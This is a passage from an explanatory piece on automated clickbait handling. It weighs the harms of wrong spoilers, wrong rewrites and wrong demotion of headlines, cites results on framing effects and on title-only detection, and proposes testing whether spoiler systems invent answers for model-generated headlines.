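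A wrong spoiler misleads the reader, who may never open the article that would correct it. A wrong rewrite does the same and also puts a false statement under the publisher's name. Both errors are visible, so someone can complain. But when a platform wrongly demotes an honest headline, the publisher loses readers without knowing why, and those readers don't know they missed the article.

Demoting headlines by a graded factor makes such mistakes less severe. An honest headline with a clickbait score of 0.2 keeps 91% of its ranking score, whereas a blocking threshold would either leave it untouched or hide it completely. Judging the headline together with the article would prevent some mistakes. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, giving four Chinese models the article as well as the headline reduced the effect of framing on their severity ratings by 54% to 80%. Seznam's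 detector can't make this comparison because its only input is the title.

### Headlines written by a model

None of these experiments looked separately at clickbait written by a language model. Readers in the rewriting studies did see machine-written text, but the model was used to improve the original. Seznam's results don't separate human-written headlines from generated ones, and the spoiling data came from posts that people had exposed as clickbait on social media.

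Generated headlines could be especially hard to spoil, because a generator can raise a question that the article never answers. For example, the system built by Aperstein and colleagues added a question about the cost to taxpayers to a headline about a Pentagon contract. The right spoiler for such a headline may be "The article doesn't say". A system trained only on headlines with known spoilers has no examples of that answer, so it will probably offer some other detail from the article. A fair test would mix generated headlines whose questions the article answers with ones it doesn't, and count how often the system invents an answer.
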